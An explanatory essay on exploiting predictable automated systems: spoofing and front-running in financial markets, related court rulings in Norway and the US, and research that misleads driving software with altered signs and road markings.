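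The benefit is small, however. The largest improvement in the table is about 0.7 percent of the traders' gains, and some of the improvements are within the sampling error. Hiding more than one price was no better, and hiding four was sometimes much worse. In the highly volatile market, hiding four prices ended the spoofing, but only because traders no longer learned from the order book, and their gains fell by about 5 percent.

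Hiding even one price made things worse in the highly volatile market. Spoofing had done no measurable damage there, so hiding a price had no losses to reverse. The lack of damage fits poorly with the earlier runs, in which spoofing could drive every learner out of such a market. The two sets of runs used slightly different strategies, and the researchers acknowledge that their search can miss equilibria, so the results for volatile markets are the least reliable.

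The spoofer might also try to discover the hidden prices by placing small test orders. Although spoofers who probed often enough did earn more in their tests, Wang and colleagues conclude that the effort and risk exceed the gains, because so many orders would be impractical and would attract attention. They may be right, but that depends on how closely the exchange is watching, which isn't part of the simulation.

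On a real exchange, unlike the simulated one, many ordinary investors would also object to trading without the best buy and sell prices, which they use to find out what a share costs.

### Spoofing on the Korea Exchange

An exchange can make spoofing harder without hiding its best prices. In *Microstructure-based manipulation*, Lee, Eom and Park (2013) studied the Korea Exchange, which published order totals that a trader could distort by placing orders unlikely to be filled. For example, a large buy order far below the current price made demand look stronger with little risk that anyone would accept it.

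The researchers had the exchange's complete record of orders and trades during the day, with a code for each account. Unlike users of public data, they could tell whether the person who placed a large buy order was also selling.

About half of the spoofing orders came from day traders, who buy and sell the same share within a day. Lee and colleagues found that the spoofers made substantial extra profits. The shares they chose had lower prices, more volatile returns and less transparent management than others, and the companies were smaller. The choice of smaller companies matches the simulations, in which spoofing worked better in smaller markets. Another possible explanation for the choice of shares is that day traders prefer volatile ones whether or not they spoof.

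The exchange then changed which order totals it displayed, and the frequency of spoofing orders "decreased drastically." This is some of the best evidence that people were exploiting how others reacted to the displayed totals. Traders who wanted these orders filled would have had no obvious reason to stop placing them once they no longer counted toward a published number.

The evidence on whether the change reduced spoofing overall is weaker. The researchers couldn't observe intent, so they defined spoofing by what an order looked like, using rules with preset thresholds, according to *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*. A definition designed around the old display would miss spoofers who switched to a method suited to the new one. The study also compares one exchange before and after the change, so anything else that happened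 around the same time, such as stricter policing or a quieter market, could have contributed. Taking the same measurements on a similar exchange that kept its old rule would help separate these causes.

The Korean change probably hurt honest traders less than hiding the best prices would. In the simulations, learners did almost as well when they ignored orders at one price away from the best ones. Orders that are unlikely to trade contain little information about what people will pay, so leaving them out of a displayed total hurts spoofers more than anyone else.

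Yun-Yi Wang (2015) found profitable spoofing in Taiwanese index futures, as researchers have in Korea. It happened mostly at busy times, and Wang concluded that it made the market less stable.

A pattern of orders that looks like spoofing doesn't prove that anyone planned it. In a 2024 presentation, *Spoofing and Manipulating*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas described a model in which trading algorithms come to manipulate the order book without anybody intending it, because certain actions are profitable when they happen in a particular order. They say that conditions on Nasdaq make this possible and that the result applies to any learning algorithm. This makes market data even harder to interpret, because the question in the Korean data was what a person intended when placing an order, while the owner of a learning program may have intended only to make a profit. The false signal is the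 same either way, so the programs it misleads still lose money.

### Index funds that buy on known dates

Traders can also profit from a rule without sending any false signal. An index fund holds the shares on a published list, such as the S&P 500 list of large US companies. When the company that maintains the list announces a change, the funds have to buy the new share and sell the old one, and other traders know roughly when.

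*The Hidden Costs of Indexing* (Lee, 2011) describes how Berkshire Hathaway's share price rose from $68 to around $76 in the few days after Standard & Poor's announced, on January 26, 2010, that the company would join the S&P 500. The price rose because traders knew that funds with more than a trillion dollars would have to buy the shares on February 12. It's hard to see how joining an index could make the company itself worth almost 12 percent more.

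Petajisto (2011), in *The index premium and its hidden cost for index funds*, measured such price changes from 1990 to 2005, between the announcement and the day the change took effect:

| | S&P 500 | Russell 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average price change of added shares | +8.8% | +4.7% |
| Average price change of removed shares | −15.1% | −4.6% |
| Yearly cost to index investors, lower bound | 0.21–0.28% | 0.38–0.77% |

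The Russell 2000 is an index of smaller US companies. Someone with $10,000 in a fund that tracked it would have lost at least $38 to $77 a year. For comparison, if shares making up 2 percent of a fund join the index in a year, the fund might pay 8.8 percent more for them than it would have paid at the announcement. The extra cost would then be 0.02 × 8.8 ≈ 0.18 percent of the fund, or about $18 on $10,000.

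This cost is easy to overlook because the index adds the new share at the same raised price. A fund that buys at that price therefore matches the index, and its manager appears to have done a good job.

Petajisto's figures measure what it costs funds to be large and predictable, but they don't show how much of that money went to people who traded ahead of the funds. A fund that buys a large number of shares pushes up the price even if nobody expects the purchase. Traders who buy early make some of that rise happen sooner, but they also sell to the funds when the funds need shares, so the price on that day might be even higher without them. Some of the people who bought after the announcement may also have had other reasons for buying.

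Petajisto found that the effect grew until 2000 and then declined. This may be because more traders learned to anticipate the index changes and competed the profit away, although the data don't prove that. In *The Hidden Costs of Index Replication*, Swedroe reports more recent research, covering 2019 to 2023, that measures a much shorter window. In roughly the last ten seconds before the market closed on the day of the change, added shares rose by 0.09 percent compared with shares whose place in the index didn't change. By the next morning they had lost more than that gain. The rise and fall almost certainly came from the funds' own buying, since the companies themselves would hardly have changed in ten seconds. But the figure leaves out any rise in the days before, so it doesn't show that the total cost is now this small.

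### Funds that hide their trades

If being predictable is expensive, funds that keep their plans to themselves should pay less. Li, in *Should Passive Investors Actively Manage Their Trades?*, tested this using the daily holdings of exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are funds whose own shares trade on an exchange. Sida Li sorted the funds by how they adjust their holdings:

| Type of fund | Share of funds | Trading cost |
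|---|---|---|
| Follows a public index with announced changes and trades everything on the day | 56% | 0.67% per trade |
| Spreads its trades over ten days | 7% | 0.34 points less |
| Uses its own index and doesn't announce changes | 37% | 0.30 points less |

The 0.67 percent cost is three times what institutions pay for trades of a similar size. According to ETF Stream's *Index rebalancing costs and the role of ETF portfolio managers*, it comes from the rise in prices over the five days before the change. Li's paper puts the total at $3.9 billion a year for US ETFs that follow share indexes, and attributes it to front-running.

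So the funds that hid either what they would trade or when they would trade it paid about half as much. They still paid more than an ordinary institution, which suggests that other traders could guess part of what they were doing, or that the shares were harder to buy.

The funds in this comparison chose their own methods, so the savings may partly have other causes. A fund with its own index may hold shares that are easier to trade or have a more skilled trading desk. The savings might also shrink if every fund used the same method. Thousands of funds that spread their buying over the same ten days would still have to buy the same number of shares, and other traders would soon learn the new schedule. A single fund that changes its method while the rest stay predictable is in a better position.

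Managers still have a reason to stay predictable, because they are judged on how closely their funds match the index. Spreading out trades makes a fund's return differ slightly from the index. According to Li's figures, quoted in The Evidence-Based Investor, funds that spread out their trades earned an extra 0.073 percent a year, and their returns typically deviated from the index by 0.106 percent. For a retirement account that reaches $2 million after 30 years, the savings would be about $29,000. Investors would probably accept that, but a manager has to explain the deviation, and nobody asks about a cost that is built into the index.

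The industry has defended its methods. ETF Stream objects that Li's research overlooks the tools that managers have for reducing these costs. Some of those tools may not show up in records of fund holdings, but the records do show that more than half of the funds traded on the day everyone expected. BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, publishes the holdings of its ETFs every day. *Brace for the Most Expensive Manic Minutes of the Trading Year*, in Financial Advisor, reports the argument of Samantha Merwin, who works on ETF policy at BlackRock, that this openness helps other traders supply what the funds need. BlackRock's competitor Vanguard publishes holdings only at the end of each month, so it can spread out its trades unobserved. BlackRock's argument matches the theory of announced trading, but Li's figures suggest that the competition to fill announced orders isn't strong enough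 in the shares that index funds buy.

### An oil fund with announced trades

The evidence for BlackRock's view is better in the oil market. An oil fund usually holds futures, which are contracts to buy oil at a set price on a later date, because storing barrels is expensive. Before each contract expires, the fund has to sell it and buy one that expires later, which traders call a roll. Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues note in *Predatory or Sunshine Trading?* (2012) that these rolls are large and that the funds announce them in advance.

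The best-known fund, the United States Oil Fund, had fallen behind the price of oil, and many people on Wall Street assumed that other traders were exploiting the rolls. The fund's shares started out at about the price of a barrel, but in October 2012 a share cost $34.04 while oil futures cost $90.99 a barrel (Goyenko, 2012). But a fund like this can fall behind the oil price without any exploitation. If contracts with later dates cost more than the current price of oil, and the price of oil doesn't go up, each contract loses value as its date approaches.

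Bessembinder and colleagues found no systematic predation in a large fund's regular trades. Using records of individual trading accounts, they compared the days when the fund rolled its contracts with other days. Predators should make it harder and more expensive for the fund to trade. Instead, on roll days the difference between the best buy and sell prices was smaller, the order book contained more orders near the current price, and prices recovered faster after large trades. More accounts also supplied liquidity, meaning they stood ready to take the other side of trades.

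This is stronger evidence about motives than prices alone, because the researchers could follow what each account did. A few traders may still have profited from the announcement. Each roll cost the fund about 0.3 percent. Some of that is what any large trader pays for having others take the opposite side at short notice, and it would be odd to call that part exploitation.

The fund drew suspicion again in April 2020, when the price of an oil futures contract fell below zero and commentators blamed the fund for moving its money out of the contract before it expired. Fernandez-Perez, Fuertes and Miffre (2021) found that the fund's trades hadn't caused the fall. They point to other causes, including the collapse in demand during the pandemic, a dispute between Russia and Saudi Arabia that increased supply, and the growing amount of oil in storage at the contract's delivery point.

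Differences between oil futures and small-company shares could explain why the oil fund fared better than the index funds. Goyenko noted that traders exchanged an average of 850 of the expiring contracts per minute on roll days, so prices probably recovered too quickly for selling ahead of the fund to be profitable. The fund also sells one contract while it buys a very similar one, so a trader who takes the other side of both carries little risk. An index fund that needs shares in a particular small company can't accept a substitute. Petajisto found that a given amount of buying moves the price more when the company is small or when its share price moves independently of the rest of the market. Theory predicts that trading ahead of a large buyer is profitable under the same conditions. A fund that buys shares in small companies therefore has much more to gain from hiding its schedule than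 one that trades oil futures.

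## Court cases on outwitting trading programs

Buying a share because index funds will soon have to buy it is legal, while spoofing on a US futures exchange is a crime. Judges have found cases in between harder to decide, such as those where someone makes real trades only to trigger a program's predictable response. Prosecutors in Norway and the United States have brought three well-known cases of this kind. They lost two and are appealing the third.

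### Timber Hill's pricing program

Timber Hill's program was a market maker, which offered to buy and sell the same shares all day and earned the difference between the two prices. The judgment of Norway's Supreme Court, *HR-2012-00919-A* (Norges Høyesterett, 2012), describes the weakness that Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby had each noticed. The program automatically moved both prices after a trade, however few shares had changed hands. A trader could therefore shift its prices with small trades and then trade back at a profit. Few other people dealt in these shares, so their orders did not interfere.

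Veiby was a business student paying for his studies and Larsen traded for a living, according to TradeWinds. The exchange's monitoring system flagged their trades several times, and on March 14, 2008, the exchange halted trading in one of the shares because its price was swinging so much. Larsen blamed a holiday. He was "bored in Florida", waiting for his family to wake up, and placed some larger trades that attracted attention, as AmCham Norway reports. An Oslo court convicted both men in October 2010:

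| | Veiby | Larsen |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the charges | 42 | 30 |
| Period | November 2007 to March 2008 | January to March 2008 |
| Profit before broker's fees | 243,000 kroner | 156,442 kroner |
| Suspended prison sentence | 120 days | 90 days |
| Amount to pay | 165,000 kroner | 105,000 kroner |

The last amounts were profits that the court confiscated, though newspapers called them fines. The two men made about 5,500 kroner (a little under $1,000) per incident before fees.

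An appeals court acquitted both in October 2011. The prosecutors appealed to the Supreme Court, which rejected the appeal by three votes to two on May 2, 2012.

By then, nobody disputed what the traders had done. The prosecutors argued that the traders had bought shares to change the price rather than to own them, so their purchases signaled an interest that didn't exist and disturbed the way the market sets prices. The traders replied that they had given no false information, lacked the financial power to control a market, and had helped the market by removing an inefficient participant.

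All five judges agreed that the trades fit the wording of Norway's ban on market manipulation, which covers trades that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price. Judge Webster, who wrote the majority's opinion, pointed out that many people buy shares only in the hope of profiting from a price swing. Larsen and Veiby, however, had created the swing. Two experts testified that a sensible trader who watched the pattern would have understood it, but Webster thought this took a trained eye, because others could see only the broker, not that the orders all came from one person. The trades fit the ban's wording even though the purchases were real and sometimes lost money, and even though the artificial prices lasted only minutes. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled, in a case about a price that lasted one second, that an artificial price need not last for any particular time.

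Norwegian courts can still acquit people whose conduct fits the words of a law if lawmakers didn't mean to punish that conduct. Webster's example of why trading needs this exception is an investor who wants a lot of shares but places only small orders to avoid driving up the price. This misleads everyone about the demand for the share, but nobody thinks it should be a crime.

Webster decided whether the exception covered Larsen and Veiby mainly by asking how people in the market regarded such trading and whether it could harm the market. The traders' clear aim of moving the price counted against them, and Webster couldn't find a respectable purpose for it. But the experts and a number of market participants considered the method generally accepted. The two were small traders who had traded openly and moved prices only briefly. Timber Hill had also stopped adjusting its prices in this way,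 which removed an inefficiency.

Webster also considered that a firm may sensibly run a program that others can exploit, because a better one might cost more than the losses. In the simulated markets, traders who learned from the order book were often in that position. Webster had misgivings about using criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to a rule the firm had programmed. Even so, according to the majority's opinion, Webster had some doubt in deciding to acquit.

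Judge Tønder, writing for the minority, thought that the traders had created artificial prices only to profit from them, which couldn't be a legitimate reason. In Tønder's view, they should have told the financial regulator if they wanted to expose a weakness, but they used it until they were caught. Tønder also rejected the idea that they had merely beaten a bad trader. A person who traded this way would soon notice the losses and stop, but the program couldn't, so Larsen and Veiby could carry on for months. Timber Hill may not have been the only firm affected. A manager at the Norwegian bank DnB NOR contacted the exchange several times, and the swings in one of the shares affected the prices of the bank's derivatives.

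Tønder is right that a fixed program doesn't learn from its losses, but its owner can. Timber Hill had a record of every losing trade and could change the program. The point about other traders seems stronger, because an outsider who bought at the artificial price could not have prevented it. But there were few such outsiders in this case, because the thin trading that made the program easy to exploit also limited how many people could be harmed.

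The ruling left the limits unclear. In the slides for a talk a month later, the prosecutor asked whether people were now free to manipulate the market when the other party is a robot (Knudsen, 2012, *Robotsaken*). The prosecutor answered that it depends on the facts of each case, since the majority had been in doubt, the minority had disagreed, and a new EU regulation was on its way. Larsen's lawyer was disappointed that the court hadn't given clearer guidelines. Sverre Nilsen, a reporter who followed the trial, called the case against the two men "one of the most unpopular" in Norway.

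### A trap for MEV bots

The second case concerns programs that profit from other people's predictable orders. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record of cryptocurrency transactions that many computers maintain together. Computers called validators take turns adding new transactions in batches called blocks. MEV (maximal extractable value) bots are programs that profit from the order in which a blockchain processes transactions. Some make sandwich trades, in which the bot detects that someone is about to buy a cryptocurrency, buys it first, lets that person's purchase push up the price, and immediately sells. This is front-running, and a bot that does it whenever it finds a suitable order is itself predictable.

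Prosecutors alleged that two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, exploited the predictability of trading bots in April 2023. According to Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, they placed eight transactions as bait, and the bots set up trades around them. The brothers also ran their own validators. A bug in MEV-Boost, software that most validators use, let them see the contents of a block before it was final and swap in their own transactions. In around 12 seconds, the brothers gained about $25 million, and the bots were left holding cryptocurrency that hardly anyone wanted to buy. In one example from the trial, a bot paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25.

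The law firm Steptoe believed this was the first federal criminal trial over an MEV exploit. The main charge was wire fraud, which requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could influence the victim's decision. In *Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss*, the brothers' lawyers argued that the indictment alleged no such statement and that their clients had no fair notice that the conduct was illegal.

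At the trial, the two sides largely agreed on what had happened but disputed whether anyone had been defrauded. The prosecutors said that the brothers had posed as honest validators. The defense answered that a validator is just code, which can't pose as anything. Blockworks' opinion piece *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules* lists some of the comparisons the lawyers offered the jury, including stealing a base in baseball (the defense) and taking a device into a casino to beat the system (the prosecution). The jurors sent the judge at least eleven notes. In one, they wrote, "Yesterday, some cried." In November 2025, Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial because the jurors couldn't agree.

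DL News' *Court dispatch* reports the hearing on the prosecutors' request for another trial and the brothers' request that Clarke acquit them. Danielle Kudla, for the prosecution, argued that almost every step had served to trick the bots, and that the bots' owners had testified they would have stopped the trades had they known what was coming. MEV-Boost had no terms of service, but according to its specifications it was designed to keep validators from changing blocks, and its makers fixed the bug within a day. Patrick Looby, for James Peraire-Bueno, said the bait transactions carried no promise about the order of transactions in the block.

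Clarke asked whether the penalty Ethereum charged the brothers for submitting an invalid signature worked like a rule. Looby said it was only a "disincentive." That distinction isn't very convincing, since most fines could be described the same way. But the fraud charge depended on a false statement, and a penalty built into software doesn't by itself turn the conduct into a false statement to the bots.

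On November 16, 2026, Clarke acquitted the brothers on all three counts, and there will be no second trial. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes Clarke as writing that the question was whether the evidence could support a conviction for fraud, not whether their conduct was "right or moral." Clarke found no misrepresentation in the transactions. The brothers had also sent false data to access the block's contents, but the receiving software never checked it, so the falsehood "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient." Clarke described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use," and noted that the trades did not take place on a regulated market with rules against them. The money-laundering count failed because it depended on the proceeds of the alleged fraud.

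Under this reasoning, the case for fraud would have been stronger if the software had checked the data and the brothers had fooled it, because their false data would then have been material. Oddly, this means fraud law gives more protection to the owner of a program that checks its data and gets fooled than to the owner of one that doesn't check at all. Developers can add a missing check, as the makers of MEV-Boost did, but that doesn't return the lost money. Clarke left open whether the conduct broke laws that the prosecutors hadn't used.

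The Norwegian judges would probably have seen the bait differently. An order to buy suggests that somebody wants to buy, and all five judges thought that purchases made to provoke a program could mislead the market about demand. But they were applying a law against misleading signals, while Clarke was applying a law against lying for money. Coin Center, a think tank that supports cryptocurrency, told Clarke's court that a conviction would impose "a novel and alien code of conduct" on validators. Nobody had written a rule for Ethereum against baiting other traders with false orders, but "novel" is an overstatement because this is a familiar offense on ordinary exchanges.

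### Borrowing from a program

Looby also compared James Peraire-Bueno to Avraham Eisenberg, who took about $110 million in cryptocurrency from Mango Markets in October 2022. Mango Markets was a trading platform whose program automatically lent money against customers' holdings. Eisenberg traded with himself to drive up the price of the platform's own token, then borrowed against the inflated value. He called this a "successful and legal trading strategy," according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

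A jury disagreed in 2024 and convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions. The commodities convictions failed because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place, not because the judge found the manipulation legal. They had tried to connect the case to the New York district through a vendor whose Manhattan staff helped detect the manipulation, and through an investor in Poughkeepsie who couldn't withdraw money. According to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), Subramanian held that neither the detection nor the failed withdrawal was an essential part of the crimes.

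Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud for a reason closer to Clarke's. Eisenberg had argued that the platform was "permissionless and automatic", so nothing he represented to it could have influenced whether it lent to him. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the judge found too little evidence that Eisenberg had misrepresented anything, because the platform had no rules about borrowing, no ban on manipulation and no formal requirement to repay. Customers only had a function labeled "borrow", and the prosecutors said that by using it Eisenberg had implied that his collateral was valuable. Subramanian replied that the platform measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg hadn't said anything untrue.

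The prosecutors appealed in December 2025. They argue that the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that under the platform's user guide, borrowers were supposed to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also compare the program to the software banks use to approve loans. Someone who lies in an online loan application deceives the bank even if no employee reads it, so the comparison is a good answer to the idea that nobody can defraud an automatic system. It is a weaker answer to Subramanian's other point, because the token really was trading at the price the program used. That price was misleading because Eisenberg's own trades had produced it, but he did not have to disclose this on any form.

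The appeal still seems to be undecided. If the prosecutors win, the court could restore the jury's verdict. That can't happen in the Peraire-Bueno case, because that jury never reached a verdict, and in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977) the US Supreme Court ruled that the government can't appeal an acquittal that follows a deadlocked jury.

### Why spoofers are convicted

US courts convict spoofers even when the traders they mislead are programs, so the acquittals don't come from a general rule that people may deceive a machine. The convictions rest on the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which forbids the spoofing order itself, whoever or whatever responds to it, so a prosecutor doesn't have to show that a victim relied on a false statement.

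Michael Coscia, a futures trader, was the first person to stand trial under this law. He used a program to place large orders that he planned to cancel, and made about $1.4 million in under three months. A jury convicted him in 2015, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. On appeal, Coscia argued that his orders were genuine because anyone could have accepted them before he withdrew them. The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument in 2017, reasoning that the scheme was deceitful because he intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them.

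Like Coscia, Larsen and Veiby placed orders to provoke a response and risked a real trade. But they went through with their purchases, which gave them a better claim to have traded openly. Their trades also mainly affected one firm's program, while Coscia's orders misled anyone who relied on the order book. US law left the court in Coscia's case less room than the Norwegian judges had to consider whether the market accepted the practice or how much harm it did.

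Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. US authorities had linked his orders to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. In 2020, after he had cooperated with the government, a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. Later that year, JPMorgan agreed to pay more than $920 million over its traders' spoofing in precious metals and US government debt, in a deal that put off criminal charges against the bank. The three traders whose convictions the Seventh Circuit upheld in 2025 had all worked for JPMorgan.

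European law focuses on the effect of orders. *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, a penalty decision by Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, quotes the EU's Market Abuse Regulation. The regulation covers placing, changing or cancelling orders by any means, including algorithms, if this has a manipulative effect and, for example, makes it harder for others to identify genuine orders. According to Webster in the Timber Hill judgment, the drafters of the earlier EU rules took this approach because they expected a trader's purpose to be hard to prove. A rule based on effects also suits cases in which a learning program manipulates the order book without its owner having planned it. But it can cover honest trading too, which is why the Norwegian court needed an exception.

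A trader can also commit market abuse by getting someone else to place the orders. In *7722656 Canada Inc formerly Swift Trade and Peter Beck*, a British case that the Upper Tribunal heard in 2012, a Canadian firm used contracts for difference, which pay out according to changes in a share's price. The firm knew that the other party to these contracts would protect itself by placing orders for the shares, and it counted on this. The tribunal found that the firm had manipulated share prices, even though its own contracts weren't orders for shares.

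### What reaches a court

Trials can settle some questions that market data can't. The Korean researchers had to infer from an order's shape whether it was spoofing, while the Norwegian judges knew who had traded, which incidents were profitable and why the traders had acted as they did. Larsen and Veiby themselves said that they understood the program. Cases also show which norms judges apply when no rule mentions the conduct. Other traders' opinions helped the defendants in Norway, and the absence of terms of service helped the defence in New York.

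Court cases are a poor guide to how common exploitation is. The exchange's alarms set off the Norwegian investigation, so someone who traded less conspicuously might never have appeared in the records. The charges cover 72 incidents, but the two men placed thousands of trades in those months. Larsen said in 2012 that he was still outwitting trading programs. He told the Financial Times that the Swiss bank UBS had forgotten to set a lower limit in one of its algorithms, and he bought some shares cheaply. The bank phoned to ask him to reverse the trade, and he refused. No prosecutor was involved, and the incident would have gone unrecorded if he hadn't talked about it.

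Prosecutors also choose which kinds of exploitation to pursue. The first federal trial over an MEV exploit was of two brothers who trapped trading bots, even though the bots ordinarily profited from other people's orders. The brothers' conduct may have looked more like fraud, or $25 million disappearing in 12 seconds may have been easier to notice than small losses spread over many customers. The amounts in court records, from less than $1,000 per incident in Oslo to $110 million at Mango Markets, therefore come from cases that somebody noticed and thought worth prosecuting.

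## Security tests with altered road markings and signs

Spoofers are taken to court for making money by misleading trading programs. Security researchers have misled driving software in a similar way, using altered signs and false road markings, but they did so to find weaknesses, which they then reported to the carmakers. Their tests can show that a false signal works, but they can't show that anyone uses one for gain.

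### Why software misreads the road

The programs that read signs and find lanes are mostly neural networks, which learn from many example pictures instead of following rules an engineer wrote. During training, a network picks up whatever visual cues separate one kind of picture from another. Some are cues a person would use, such as the shape of a stop sign, and others are details people overlook or would ignore. Someone who works out which cues matter to the network can alter a sign so that the network no longer recognizes it but people still do.

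People also use knowledge beyond what they can see. A driver who sees a stray line leading into oncoming traffic will assume that somebody made a mistake. Software that steers by the lines it detects will follow the line unless its designers added a separate check.

Making driving software better at reading ordinary roads can make it easier to fool with false markings. A Chinese security team tested Tesla's Autopilot, which steers while the driver supervises, and found that it coped well with broken or partly hidden lane lines. According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, this strength also made Autopilot more sensitive to false markings.

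Driving software can also get stuck when it reads everything correctly. James Bridle's artwork "Autonomous Trap 001" (2017) shows a car inside a ring of road markings that allow traffic to enter but not to leave. A car that never broke a traffic rule would stay there forever. Researchers later found a similar problem in real driving software. According to a UC Irvine press release (2022), ordinary roadside objects, such as boxes and bicycles, made cars stop permanently on empty roads and at intersections. The cars ran Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, and the fault was in the part that plans what to do next. Ziwen Wan, who led the study, said that designers have good reasons to make this part very cautious, but that this caution can turn the car into an obstruction.

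### The early demonstrations

In the best-known test, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues altered a real stop sign so that a sign-reading program mistook it for a different sign. The program misread the sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8 percent of the video frames from a moving car. In the laboratory, it read the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit, according to a review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

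The program was a research model, not part of any car on sale. It was also a classifier, which decides what a picture of a sign shows, whereas cars more commonly use detectors, which have to find the signs in a whole street scene. Other researchers soon replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), and the 2019 review still judged such signs not to be dangerous to detectors. However, Eykholt and colleagues published a method aimed at detectors in 2018, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first success against the sign reader of a commercial car.

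Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, used false road markings to make a Tesla on Autopilot steer into the oncoming lane (*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, 2019). The team also turned on the car's wipers in dry conditions by showing it an image, and steered the car with a gamepad after breaking into its computer. The gamepad test was ordinary hacking, unrelated to how the car interprets the road.

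In reply, Tesla said that it had fixed the main weakness behind the gamepad test in 2017 and 2018, before the team reported it, and that the wiper test didn't resemble anything a driver would face. It called the lane result "not a real-world concern," because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be prepared to. Tesla praised the team's skill, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, called the report "solid work," but the company paid no reward for it, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*.

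Tesla's answer on lanes works only if the driver has time to react. Sato, Shen and colleagues tested this in *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) on OpenPilot, an open-source system that keeps a car in its lane. They replayed 80 scenes from recorded drives with an altered road surface added to the images. The software steered the car out of its lane in at least 97.5 percent of cases, in about 0.9 seconds on average. Drivers need about 2.5 seconds to react to a hazard. If other systems behaved the same way, even an attentive driver would usually react too late.

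However, Sato and colleagues never drove a real car over a real altered road, for safety reasons and because they had no private test track. They used recordings, a simulator, a small-scale model road, and one Toyota Camry that they fed the false lane readings electronically. The Camry hit cardboard obstacles in all ten runs. Its collision warning went off in five runs, and its automatic emergency braking never activated. This shows that the car's other safety features wouldn't have made up for a misread lane, but not how often the lane detection would misread a road in traffic.

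The researchers could also study OpenPilot's code because it is public. Most carmakers keep theirs secret. The researchers argue that other systems with the same kind of neural network have the same weakness in principle. This is plausible but untested. In August 2020 they began informing 13 companies developing lane-centering systems. Ten replied that they were investigating, according to the *Dirty Road Can Attack* website.

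### Production cars and sign memory

The best evidence on cars sold to the public comes from a partly overlapping team. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published methods for hiding signs from cars, using four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and method, with stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, and ran each combination three times.

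In 28 of the 30 combinations, the cars recognized the altered sign every time. The other two combinations fooled the car every time. Both involved the stop-sign function of the same car, which still read altered speed limits correctly. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers for signs tested on a program other than the one they were designed for. The laboratory figures are therefore not a reliable measure of the risk to a car on the road.

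Wang and colleagues told all the makers about their results and agreed not to reveal which cars they had tested. They published only a list of five models that includes the four tested. The maker of the car that failed therefore hasn't had to respond publicly, and its customers can't find out whether they own that model.

To judge whether an attack succeeded, the researchers checked only whether the correct sign appeared on the car's display. In many cars the display only informs the driver, who can see the sign anyway. Keeping a sign off the display matters most when the driver has stopped looking at the road or when the car acts on signs by itself.

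The researchers think the success rate was low partly because three of the four cars remembered a sign once they had detected it. They had not expected this design feature, since earlier work had assumed that cars forget a sign within about three seconds. Even when a sign was visible for only a second and then vanished for a minute, these three cars registered it when they drove past its position.

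This memory makes it much harder to hide a sign. Suppose that a car gets five separate chances to read a sign as it approaches, and that an alteration works half the time on each. A car with memory misses the sign only if the alteration works all five times, and the chance of this is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3 percent

But the same memory makes a false sign more effective, because the car only has to accept it once. That happens with a probability of

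1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97 percent

Averaging over the pictures, the usual way to score such tests, would give 50 percent in both cases. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier methods for hiding signs, some that had seemed to work 50 to 90 percent of the time scored 6.6 percent or less.

But memory can't explain the whole pattern, because the altered signs fooled one of the three cars with memory and not the one car without it. With four cars this may be a coincidence, but a simpler explanation probably matters more. The researchers couldn't look inside the cars' software, so they designed the signs on public research models, and a trick that works on one network often fails on another. The tests also took place on the roof of a parking structure, in sunshine, at 5 miles an hour. A slow car has more time to read a sign, so the results may understate the risk at normal speed.

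The prediction about false signs has some support. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers drove production cars from leading brands past false signs, ten times in each situation. The cars' displays showed a speed limit or a warning about children crossing in 97 percent of the runs. Current cars are therefore apparently easy to mislead with false signs, even though Wang's results show that it is fairly hard to keep them from recognizing real ones.

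No public study from 2026 seems to have repeated these tests on newer production cars or tried them on a robotaxi. The work published in 2026 mostly uses photographs, simulations and small research vehicles, so the 2025 results are the latest evidence on cars that people can buy.

### What makes a car harder to mislead

Misreading one picture doesn't necessarily change how a car drives, because the software combines many pictures, tracks objects over time and plans a path before it steers or brakes. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier tests in which a car's detector missed more than 70 percent of what it should have detected, yet the complete system drove normally. Likewise, *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) notes that only some of the alterations researchers design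 cause unsafe driving.

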